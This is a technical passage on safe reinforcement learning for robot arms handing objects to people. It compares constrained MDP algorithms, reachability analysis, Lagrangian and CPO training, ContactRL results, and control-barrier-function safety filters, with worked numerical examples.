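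McMahan's 2024 algorithm looks for the lowest cost that achieves a given reward, instead of the highest reward within a budget. It gives each state a demand, which is the reward that the robot still has to earn from there, and each action divides that demand among the states that may follow. The algorithm rounds the demands but not the costs, so the policy loses a little reward but stays within its budget. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) rounds the budgets instead, so the policy earns at least as much as the true optimum but may exceed its budget by a small amount ε. The second approach covers more kinds of constraint.

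| Constraint | Exact solution | Polynomial-time approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, random choice allowed | Polynomial | Not needed |
| Average cost, deterministic policy | NP-hard | Reward within ε of the best, limit met |
| Running total at every moment | NP-hard | Reward within ε of the best, limit met |
| Probability that the total exceeds the limit | NP-hard | Full reward, limit and probability each exceeded by up to ε |
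| A few such constraints at once | NP-hard even to find any valid policy | Full reward, each limit exceeded by up to ε |

All these approximations require a finite list of states or a way to make one. The 2024 algorithm handles one constraint and needs rewards that are either non-negative or not too large. The 2025 algorithm needs bounded costs. It also needs a fixed number of constraints, because its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states for one constraint, the tenth for two and the fourteenth for three. An extension to continuous states assumes that the state lies in an interval and that rewards, costs and transition probabilities change only gradually with it. Contact with a person fits that last assumption poorly, because force changes quickly with position. At the standard's stiffness for a hand, 75 N/mm, a movement of 0.04 mm changes the force by 3 N, so a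 grid that keeps the force error below 3 N needs very small cells.

Exceeding a limit by ε may be acceptable for battery charge, but it is a problem when the limit is the threshold for injury. The designer can lower the budget by ε in advance, but McMahan and Zhu show that the achievable reward can then fall abruptly. In the example with three parts, a strain budget of 10 allows a saving of 14 seconds. If the budget is reduced by 1%, to 9.9, the two lighter parts together exceed it, and the best saving drops by more than a third, to 9 seconds.

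The running times are polynomial but large. The 2024 algorithm's bound is proportional to H⁷S⁵A/ε³ when rewards are at most 1, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10²⁸ operations, ignoring constant factors. McMahan mentions a refinement that improves the running time quadratically, but this example is small, since 100 states can represent only two joint angles with ten values each.

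McMahan also tested a learned function in place of the exact table of budgets on the knapsack problem. The learned function ran faster than both the rounding algorithm and the textbook knapsack method, and all three packed valuable sets of items. The textbook method never exceeded the weight limit and the rounding algorithm almost never did, but the learned function was the worst at staying within it. McMahan expects that a learned function would probably be the only practical option for very large state spaces.

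Better algorithms are unlikely to remove these compromises. McMahan proves that the 2025 guarantees are the best possible unless P = NP. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis removed the basis for several hardness results listed in Computational Complexity, but it does not affect McMahan's lower bounds, which assume only P ≠ NP.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For a hard constraint on distance or speed, the elimination procedure has a counterpart that works with continuous motion and treats the person as an opponent. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* assigns each state a value V(s), the highest value of c that the person can bring about, now or later, when the robot does its best to prevent it. If V(s) ≤ 0, the robot can stay safe whatever the person does. In discrete time, the value satisfies

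V(s) = max{ c(s), minₐ max_w V(s′) }

where a is the robot's action, w is the person's movement and s′ is the state that results from both. A computer starts with V = c and applies the formula to every state until the values stop changing. In continuous time, the formula becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

Suppose a gripper moves at 1 m/s towards a hand resting on the table 0.15 m away, and its brakes can slow it at 2.5 m/s². Let c be minus the distance to the hand, so that c becomes positive when the gripper passes the point of contact. The gripper needs 1²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.2 m to stop, so it will overshoot by 0.05 m even under full braking, and V = 0.05. The robot should have started to brake at least 0.05 m earlier. Checking V would reveal this in time, but checking c alone would not, because c is still −0.15 and looks safe.

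The robot can also use the value to determine when to intervene. It can follow the policy as long as V would stay below zero after the proposed action, and needs to brake only when V would reach zero. No safe method could be less conservative under the same model. Once the table of values exists, looking one up takes almost no time.

The table becomes too large as more numbers are added. With 100 values for each number, a table for the distance and speed in this example has 10,000 cells. A table for four numbers has 100 million cells, and one for six has a trillion, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The full handover example has 20 numbers, so its table needs about 10²⁶ cells even with 20 values for each. The computer would also have to fill the table again after any change to the tool or the payload, because either change affects how the arm brakes.

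Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in zero-sum games with chance events and perfect information. If a designer divides the state space into cells and adds random disturbances, the result is a game of this kind in which the robot and the person take turns. But the running time still depends on the number of cells, because the cells are part of the input.

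### Exact reachable sets

The robot could start from its current state and work out where it and the person might be over the next fraction of a second, instead of preparing a table for every state. Thumm and colleagues define the exact reachable set at time t as every state that some combination of starting state, control input and disturbance leads to. They note that computing this set is impossible in general.

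Exact solutions are easy to compute for very simple models. For a point that can move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s, the exact set of positions it can reach after t seconds is a ball of radius 1.6t metres around its starting point. An arm is more complicated, because its joints affect one another and its equations of motion contain sines and cosines of the joint angles. Disturbances can also vary in infinitely many ways during the interval. Simulating a million of the possible motions gives a million points in the set, but a collision could still occur at a point between them.

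### Hidden intentions

The methods so far assume that the robot knows the state. Brunke and colleagues make the same assumption in their survey and leave out the problem of estimating the state from sensor data. This is reasonable for a robot arm, since each joint has a sensor, but no sensor measures whether the person is about to reach forward.

A *partially observed Markov decision process* (POMDP) treats the person's intention as a part of the state that the robot can't see. The policy then depends on a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible intention. Suppose the robot starts with 50% for reaching and 50% for scratching. The hand then moves 2 cm forward, which happens in 80% of reaches and 20% of scratches. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reach rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. With two possible intentions, the belief adds one continuous variable to the state, and with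 five it adds four. Allowing 20 values for each of those four variables makes the table 160,000 times larger.

The robot also has to consider what it might learn later. It may be worth slowing down briefly to see where the hand goes, so a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, deterministic plans for five steps and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten steps, which is one second of the handover. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving such problems over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is a class of problems that includes NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. McMahan cites an approximation scheme by Khonji and colleagues for the constrained version, but it works only if the number of steps is a fixed constant.

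SARA shield accounts for every movement the person could make up to an assumed speed limit, so it does not need to infer the hidden variable, the person's intention. Its answer is therefore valid for every intention, including unlikely ones, which is one reason such filters are conservative.

### Three ways out, and their prices

A designer who can't compute the exact answer can *over-approximate* it by computing a simpler set that certainly contains the exact one. Thumm and colleagues do this for both the robot and the person, using capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. If the larger sets don't touch, the exact sets can't touch either, so the method still gives a hard guarantee under the model's assumptions. But the robot also slows down or stops for collisions that could not happen.

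Over-approximation quickly becomes more conservative as the prediction covers a longer time. The ball around a point on the hand has a radius of 0.16 m after 0.1 s and 0.8 m after 0.5 s, which is 125 times the volume. Errors in the robot's own set can also accumulate. If each step of the calculation enlarges the set by 5%, after 20 steps it is 2.65 times as large as it should be. Over-approximation therefore works best for robots that can stop quickly, because they need only short predictions.

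Another option is to restrict the form of the constraint or the model until an efficient method applies. A designer might drop the rule that allows slow contact and only require the robot to keep its distance. That simplifies the check but makes a handover impossible. Restricting the model also has a drawback. Brunke and colleagues note that robust control, which guarantees stability against every disturbance up to a given size, is largely limited to linear systems whose behaviour doesn't change over time. An arm carrying parts of different weights is neither linear nor unchanging, so the designer has to treat the difference between the arm and the model as a disturbance, which makes the controller more cautious.

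Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. The probability of staying safe after an action is then also a weighted sum of those features, so it can be estimated from data by a regression with one weight per feature, however many states there are. They describe the assumption as a compromise that makes the computation tractable. Someone still has to find suitable features, and if the features describe the person's behaviour badly, the guarantee doesn't apply. For continuous states, the method also divides the state space into a lattice, so the number of cells again grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

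The same work illustrates the remaining option, to *accept a probability of failure*. Hashimoto and colleagues look for a set of states from which the robot can stay inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They calculate this probability backwards, starting with no steps left, when it is 1 for every state inside the set and 0 outside. For each earlier step, they use the action with the highest expected probability. After all N steps, they discard the states whose probability is below 1 − ε, then repeat the calculation with the smaller set until no more states drop out.

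The longer the robot works each day, the smaller ε has to be. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, a robot taking ten steps a second has at least a 99% chance of staying safe for ten seconds. An eight-hour shift contains 2,880 such periods, and 0.99²⁸⁸⁰ is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so the guarantee is practically useless for a whole shift. To guarantee a 99% chance of a shift without a failure, ε would have to be about 3.5 in a million.

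The estimates come from data and may be wrong, which adds a second probability to account for. The theorem by Hashimoto and colleagues requires an independent dataset for each of the N backward steps, or 100 datasets in this example. If the robot reuses its data to update the safe set during training, as it would in practice, the proof no longer covers the result without further certification. The method also needs an initial safe set.

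Learned versions of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also allow some probability of failure, though less explicitly. They replace the table with a neural network that estimates V from the state. Training adjusts the network until its outputs roughly satisfy the formula for V at a large sample of states. A network with a few hundred thousand weights can take all 20 numbers of the handover example as input, which no table could, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate for states between the samples.

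The training itself can introduce an error. To make repeated updates converge, a common version of the update discounts the future and uses V(s) = (1 − γ)c(s) + γ max{c(s), minₐ max_w V(s′)}. For the gripper that is 0.15 m from the hand at 1 m/s, with ten time steps a second, the exact value is 0.05, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 0.015, which is still positive. With γ = 0.8, it gives about −0.016, so the robot would treat the state as safe even though a collision is inevitable. Raising γ towards 1 removes this error but slows convergence.

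If the designer knew that the network was never wrong by more than 0.03 m, they could require V ≤ −0.03 and have a hard guarantee again. Proving such a bound for all states is about as difficult as filling in the table. Testing takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. If the network makes no errors on 10,000 randomly chosen states, the designer can be 95% confident that it is wrong about fewer than 0.03% of states drawn the same way. But a trained policy doesn't visit states at random. It earns more reward by moving fast and passing close to the person, which takes it to the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a small error in V is enough to cause a collision.

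## Limiting average harm during training

A designer who accepts some probability of failure can omit the safety check and put a limit on average harm into the learning objective instead. The robot then learns by trial and error to meet this limit, which is written d in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Training measures the harm the robot causes and reduces it until the average reaches d.

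### A learned price for harm

Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost. The aim is the highest J_r among the policies with J_c ≤ d. The *Lagrangian* combines both quantities into a single score:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The number λ ≥ 0 is the *multiplier*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The task is to find the policy that maximises L when λ is set, for each policy, to the value that minimises L. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy can't be the solution. If a policy stays within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the expected reward. The new problem therefore has the same solution as the original one.

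In the earlier two-action example, a fast handover earns 10 points at a cost of 1, a slow one earns 4 points at no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 0.2. If the robot is fast with probability p, then

L = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.2)

When λ is below 6, it is best to always be fast, and when λ is above 6, it is best to always be slow. At exactly 6 the two are equally good, so the optimal mixture of 20% fast and 80% slow becomes possible. The multiplier also gives the value of a looser limit. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.3 would earn another 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points.

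The robot doesn't know the right price in advance, so training adjusts it after each round of trials:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_c − d)}

Here η is a step size. Suppose that λ starts at 0, η is 1, and the robot learns the best response to each new λ. It begins with fast handovers, which exceed the limit by 0.8, so λ rises by 0.8 each round and passes 6 after eight rounds. The robot then switches to slow handovers, and λ falls by 0.2 each round until it drops below 6 and the robot is fast again for one round. From then on, one round in five is fast. The average cost over each five-round cycle is exactly the limit of 0.2, but the average cost in each fast round is 1. With 100 handovers per round, the first 800 are all fast.

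Even when a neural network policy changes gradually, the average harm it causes can still swing above and below the limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note that the proofs of convergence assume the penalty multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore produce many policies that break the limit before the multiplier is large enough to have much effect.

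### Why the computation barely rises

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a software library's documentation page, shows how little code the multiplier needs. In its example, the cost limit is 25, λ starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.035. If an episode has a cost of 50, the rule above raises λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

Many learning algorithms adjust an action's probability according to its *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. SafePO replaces the reward advantage A_r with (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), where A_c is the same quantity for cost. With λ = 0.876, reward has 53% of the weight and cost has 47%. Most of the extra computation during training comes from a second network that estimates future costs.

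Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier has a closed form that can be computed in constant time. The closed form is of little use on its own because L is linear in λ, so the best multiplier is always either zero or the largest permitted value. They instead use a short search that avoids jumps between these two values.

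After training, the robot no longer needs the multiplier or the cost network. The policy in *ContactRL* has nine inputs, two layers of 256 units and three outputs, so it takes about 69,000 multiplications to choose an action. The same network trained without a safety constraint would take just as many, whereas a filter adds computation to every control cycle.

### Steadier multipliers and constrained policy optimisation

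Stooke and colleagues traced the swings to the update rule. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost has fallen back to the limit, and by then it is too high. Control engineers call this integral control. The *PID-Lagrangian* method adds the other two parts of a standard industrial controller, which respond to the current error and to its rate of change:

λ = max{0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D}

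Δ is the current excess J_c − d, I is the accumulated excess, and D is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values are weights that the designer chooses. If the limit is 25 and the cost rises from 15 to 23, the policy does not yet violate it, but D = 8 already raises the penalty.

In simulations, the proportional term K_P Δ removed most of the swings and kept the reward high. A large K_I also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot learned less of its task. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*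 (2026) treats both versions as special cases of a controller that also estimates disturbances, and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation.

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) use data from the current policy to predict how a small change would affect reward and cost, then choose the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit d. A *trust region* restricts how far the new policy may differ from the old one, because the predictions are accurate only for small changes. With one constraint, the approximate update has a closed form, but the algorithm must still test the result and shrink the step if necessary. Stooke and colleagues call this search time-consuming.

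CPO comes with a bound on the average cost after each update:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, γ the discount factor, and ε the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the discounted total cost to exceed the limit by up to 140. But if the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, that total can't be more than 100, so with these values the bound guarantees nothing.

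Achiam and colleagues nevertheless found that CPO kept close to the limit in simulations with a point robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, while a multiplier method often over- or under-corrected. They also tried fixed penalties. In one task, the four-legged robot ignored the constraint when the penalty weight was 1, and avoided penalties but never earned a reward when the weight was 5.

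Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) reversed the ranking. It introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The limit on average safety cost was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Compared with an unconstrained method, CPO kept 78% of the reward but still had 59% of its cost above the limit. Two Lagrangian methods cut that excess to about 2% but kept only 24% and 33% of the reward. With the four-legged robot, one of them earned no reward on average.

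Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors in tasks harder than the original ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original version used, and they tuned every method by hand. They tested only algorithms available in 2019, but their results show that bounding each update does not remove the need to measure the cost.

### The price of allowing no violation

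Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much data a learner needs if it may exceed the limit slightly, and how much if it may not exceed it at all. They assume a finite number of states S and actions A, and a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action. The learner must find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

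- SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) if the average cost may exceed the limit by ε
- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) if it may not exceed the limit

Learning a near-optimal policy takes as many samples as it would with no constraint, provided the policy may exceed the limit slightly. Forbidding any violation multiplies the number of samples by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), where the *Slater constant* ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase in the worst case.

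With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the first formula gives a billion samples. The second gives 100 billion if the safest policy stays 10 below the limit, and 10 trillion if it stays only 1 below.

The difference comes from errors in the estimated cost. A learner that must not exceed the limit has to target a cost below it, and a small error can make it reject the best policy. An error of e in the cost can reduce the reward by e/((1 − γ)ζ), which is 10e when ζ = 10. To lose no more than 1 point, the learner must estimate the cost to within 0.1 instead of 1, and this tenfold increase in accuracy takes a hundred times as much data.

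Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, found the same pattern for a robot that must learn from complete episodes instead of trying any state it likes. For episodes of H steps, forbidding violations multiplies the number of episodes needed by H²/ζ², which is again 100 if H = 100 and ζ = 10.

"No violation" in these results means that the final policy's average cost is at most d. The cost of a single run of that policy may exceed d, and the policies that the robot tries while learning may have average costs above d.

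### ContactRL: force as part of the reward

*ContactRL* applies the idea to physical contact. A UR3e arm learns to pick up small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and it chooses the gripper's next small movement. Training took place entirely in simulation, where a flat 0.5 kg plate represented the hand.

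*ContactRL* uses fixed weights in the reward instead of a multiplier. Reaching the object earns 500 points, and a contact force of F newtons adds 2 × (50 − F) points, where 2 is the weight. The paper gives separate formulas for forces below and above the 50 N limit, but both simplify to 50 − F, so exceeding the limit brings no extra penalty. Together, these two terms give 580 points for a contact at 10 N and 480 for one at 60 N. The reward favors gentler contact, but the robot still earns far more from a contact that exceeds the limit than from no contact.

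The researchers compared five sets of reward weights over 1,000 simulated episodes. When the reward covered only reaching, the force exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%. The final version, which also had terms for smoothness and for slowing down near the hand, exceeded 50 N in 0.2% of episodes. They then compared this version with CPO and SAC-Lagrangian. ContactRL learns with soft actor-critic, and SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to that algorithm.

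| Method | Task success | Force above 50 N | Mean time | Mean force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.20% | 0.50 s | 9.9 N |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 0.20% | 1.08 s | 14.8 N |
| CPO | 33.33% | 2.41% | 0.35 s | 6.1 N |

The abstract gives ContactRL's success rate as 87.7%. ContactRL is more successful and faster than SAC-Lagrangian, with an equal violation rate. The comparison may favour ContactRL, because the researchers report tuning the weights in their own reward but do not report tuning the other methods' settings. CPO had the lowest mean force but by far the most violations, so a low average can hide dangerous contacts.

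A rate of 0.2% means 2 violations in 1,000 handovers. (*ContactRL* also mentions a single violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%.) A robot that performs one handover a minute performs 480 in an eight-hour shift. At 0.2%, it would exceed the limit about once a shift on average, and the probability of at least one violation in a shift would be 62%.

*ContactRL* accepts that the policy alone can't guarantee safety, so it adds an energy filter for work with people. The filter smooths the commands and scales down any speed at which the gripper's kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 J. With the 0.93 kg mass used in the paper, the maximum speed is √(2 × 0.30/0.93) = 0.80 m/s. The paper argues that this also keeps the force below 50 N, but the earlier spring model, with the standard's figures for a hand, gives about 133 N on a free hand and 212 N on a trapped one. Both are well above 50 N,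 though below the 280 N limit for short contacts.

The forces were much lower in the 360 trials with people, which covered five objects and two hand positions. They never reached 10 N, and they peaked below 7 N in 95% of trials. The policy's gentle approach probably explains more of this than the energy limit does. The participants were also told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. In 30 separate reaching tests, only half of the movements ended within 1 cm of the target. The researchers attribute this partly to differences between the simulation and the real arm, and partly to the filter, which suppresses small corrections near the target.

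### What an average is good for

These methods are attractive mainly because they need no model of how the person moves. The robot only has to measure an indicator of harm, such as force. They are also less conservative than a filter because they forbid no actions outright. Training is fast because it uses ordinary learning algorithms with no safety calculation before each action.

They can still make a robot too cautious if the multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for harm, is badly chosen. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for OmniSafe, another software library, warns that a high initial multiplier or step size can lead to low rewards, and a low one to violations. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also finds that results depend heavily on the multiplier, and notes that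 there is little evidence on how well automatic updates work. Some researchers now train a network to set a different multiplier for each state. This could penalize force heavily near a hand and lightly elsewhere, but the network may also set the multiplier too high in safe areas close to a hazard.

The main objection, which Gu and colleagues raise about learning without a model, is that the robot learns about harm by causing it. Ray and colleagues add that under standard methods that don't store past data, an agent must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Training in simulation protects people, but the policy then depends on how closely the simulated hand resembles a real one.

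Even a finished policy that meets its limit on average can exceed it in a single run. *Saute RL* measured the costs of several methods during training on a Safety Gym task with a wheeled robot. PID-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 13.7 per episode, but its 99th percentile was 83. Without any constraint, the mean was 19.9 and the 99th percentile was 68, so the constraint lowered the average but raised the cost of the worst episodes. *Saute RL*'s own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, much as McMahan and Zhu do. Its mean cost was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was zero, so fewer than one episode in 100 had any cost.

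A limit on average harm is enough when harm builds up gradually and no single event matters much. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's components as an example. Suppose each handover causes one unit of wear on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the handovers are independent, 10,000 of them cause 10,000 units on average, with a standard deviation of 500, or 5% of the total, so a designer can plan maintenance around the average. Mild discomfort, such as from a slightly rushed handover, may also be acceptable if it is rare.

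When the harm is injury, a limit on the average can only supplement a separate shield. Training under the limit makes the policy choose dangerous actions less often, and the shield has to stop the rest. Some designers also reduce the reward whenever the policy triggers the shield. The guarantee comes entirely from the shield, which must handle any action the policy might choose, including the nearly random ones at the start of training.

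## Correcting each action with a formula or a small optimisation

A filter that must handle any action the policy proposes needs a fast way to find a safe substitute. Projection chooses the closest safe action, which generally requires solving an optimisation problem in every control cycle. When the safety condition is a single linear inequality, a short formula gives that action directly.

### One linear constraint

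Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, put this formula behind a policy network and called it a *safety layer*. They start from a measured quantity c that must stay below a limit C, such as closeness to an obstacle, and assume that it changes linearly with the action over one time step:

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g·a

The vector g describes how strongly each component of the action a affects c, and g·a is the sum of the products of matching components. The action has to satisfy g·a ≤ b, where b = C − c(now) is how much c can still increase before it reaches the limit C.

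Let a₀ be the policy's proposal. If g·a₀ ≤ b, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest safe action lies on the boundary, where g·a = b. The shortest way there is straight along g, because any movement at right angles to g makes the correction longer without changing g·a. The answer therefore has the form a = a₀ − λg, and substituting this into g·a = b gives λ = (g·a₀ − b)/(g·g). One formula covers both cases:

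a = a₀ − max{0, (g·a₀ − b)/(g·g)} g

Suppose the action consists of the gripper's forward and sideways speeds in m/s, the policy's action a₀ is (0.8, 0.2), g is (1, 0.5) and b is 0.5. Then g·a₀ = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which exceeds the limit b by 0.4. Since g·g = 1.25, λ is 0.4/1.25 = 0.32, and the corrected action is (0.8 − 0.32, 0.2 − 0.16) = (0.48, 0.04). This meets the limit exactly, because 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.5. The correction also changes the gripper's direction of motion from about 14 degrees off straight ahead to about 5.

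Dalal and colleagues obtain g from a small neural network, which they train beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions. They tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the layer, they recorded no violations in any of the ten training runs per task. When they instead penalised the agent for being near the walls, many violations remained at all six margins they tried.

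The layer started to correct the ball 0.1 units from the wall of a box 1 unit wide, so the count of zero violations refers to the wall, not to the limit that the formula enforces. The random episodes ended whenever the object broke a constraint, so the network learned partly from failures. For a robot beside a person, an engineer would have to collect such data in simulation or with nobody in reach. It is also hard to judge the network by its accuracy, because when Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the network predicted better but the layer worked worse.

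### Where a provable constraint comes from

If the engineer knows the robot's equations of motion, a *control barrier function* (CBF) can supply the linear constraint, along with a proof. A CBF is a function h of the state x that is non-negative in safe states, for example the distance to the person's hand minus 0.2 m. The filter then requires

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. (More generally, αh can be any function of h that is zero at zero and rises with h.) With α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach a resting hand at 1 m/s when the margin h is 0.5 m and at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 m. Under this rule, h shrinks no faster than e^(−2t), so it never reaches zero.

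*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which restricts ḣ only on the boundary of the safe set. Some later versions required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop a robot from ever moving closer to the person. The modern condition lets the robot approach but slows it down. The condition also applies outside the safe set, so if a sensor error lets the gripper get 5 cm too close, it becomes ḣ ≥ 0.1 and the gripper has to retreat at 0.1 m/s or more.

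The condition is linear in the command for any robot whose motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + G(x)a

where f(x) is how the state changes without a command and G(x) is the effect of the command. Most robot arms fit this form. By the chain rule, ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·G(x)a, where ∇h lists how fast h changes with each part of the state. At any given moment everything except a is a known number, so the inequality is linear in a even though f, G and h may be curved functions of the state. In the notation of the safety layer, g is −∇h·G(x) and b is ∇h·f(x) + αh.

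For instance, suppose the robot commands the gripper's velocity directly and the hand is 0.42 m away in the direction (0.89, 0.45). The margin is 0.22 m, so the gripper may approach the hand at up to about 0.45 m/s, and the constraint is 0.89a₁ + 0.45a₂ ≤ 0.45. Dividing by 0.89 gives a₁ + 0.5a₂ ≤ 0.5, the constraint in the earlier example.

The term f includes the hand's own movement. If the hand approaches at 0.3 m/s, the gripper's permitted speed towards it falls from 0.45 to 0.15 m/s. If the filter instead assumes the 1.6 m/s that speed and separation monitoring uses for a walking person, the gripper would have to retreat at 1.15 m/s. It could stand still only if the hand were at least 1 m away.

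An arm driven by motor torque needs one more step, because torque changes the speed at once but the distance only later. This means ḣ doesn't depend on the torque command, so the filter can't correct ḣ by adjusting that command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) handles this by constraining position and speed together. In the example, the safety condition would be ḣ + 2h ≥ 0, whose left-hand side has a rate of change that depends on torque.

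The guarantee requires h to be a CBF. By definition, h is a CBF only if every state the theorem covers has an available command that satisfies the inequality. Defining h with a distance formula does not prove that such a command always exists.

### Several constraints and the quadratic program

A filter usually faces many constraints at once, because a person has more than one hand and a robot arm has joint limits. Correcting an action with the formula for one constraint can make it violate another. Suppose the gripper in the first example must also keep moving sideways at 0.1 m/s or more to clear the person's other hand. The proposed action (0.8, 0.2) meets this condition, but the corrected action (0.48, 0.04) does not. The closest action that meets both conditions is (0.45, 0.10), which no formula for a single constraint would give.

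Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one constraint matters at a time, which was reasonable in their tasks because one wall was usually the closest. They mention that a computer could instead try every combination of constraints that might hold exactly, since each combination has its own formula. With 20 constraints, of which at most two hold exactly, there are 211 combinations, and with 56 constraints and six joints there are up to 37 million. No single simple formula therefore covers every case, and most of the computation goes into finding the combination that applies.

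The usual alternative is a *quadratic program*, which minimises the squared distance ‖a − a₀‖² subject to gᵢ·a ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this approach for barrier conditions, with cars in mind. The problem is convex, because each linear constraint removes everything on one side of a flat boundary and the squared distance is bowl-shaped.

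Quadratic programs can be solved in polynomial time if they are convex, but the general problem is NP-hard. *Interior-point* methods solve convex programs by improving an estimate in rounds, solving a set of linear equations in each round. Solving n equations takes about n³/3 multiplications, and the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of constraints.

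*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) attaches such a solver to a policy network for a six-joint UR5 arm. It imposes 36 constraints on joint position, speed and torque, and 20 to prevent collisions. The collision constraints resemble barrier conditions: within a set range of an obstacle, the arm's approach speed is capped in proportion to how far its distance from the obstacle exceeds a minimum. Each round of the solver involves 118 unknowns and takes about 550,000 multiplications. Evaluating the one-constraint formula for all 56 constraints would take fewer than 1,000.

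The solver added 4 ms to a simulated training step that already took 60 ms. Over 7,000 simulated episodes, the arm learned to reach its targets without a collision, whereas an unconstrained policy learned to reach but not to avoid the obstacle. How fast the arm learned depended on whether training used the proposed or the corrected actions, because projection changes what the policy can learn from. Pham and colleagues then trained a real arm for six hours to reach a fixed point beside a cake, and it never touched the cake. Neither the target nor the cake moved, so the experiment provides little evidence about avoiding a person's moving hand. The researchers add that safety constraints are hard to formulate when the dynamics are uncertain, and that constraints based on vision are only as good as the vision system.

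### Merging many constraints into one

Another way to restore a closed form is to replace all the barrier functions with a single one. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, combine N functions h₁ to h_N into

h = −(1/κ) ln(Σ e^(−κhᵢ))

This is a *log-sum-exp* formula, and κ controls how closely it approximates the smallest margin. The constraint with the smallest margin dominates the sum. With κ = 50 and margins of 0.10 and 0.50 m, the merged value h is 0.10 m to many decimal places. Because h never exceeds the smallest margin, keeping it at or above zero satisfies every constraint.

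The merged value can, however, be lower than the smallest margin by up to ln(N)/κ. With κ = 50, two equal margins of 0.10 m merge to 0.086 m, and with 20 margins the gap can reach 3.0/50 = 0.06 m. If all 20 margins are 0.05 m, the merged value is −0.01 m, and the robot has to back away even though it has broken no constraint. The full gap occurs only when all the margins are equal. A handover comes close to that, because many points on the fingers and palm are about equally far from the gripper.

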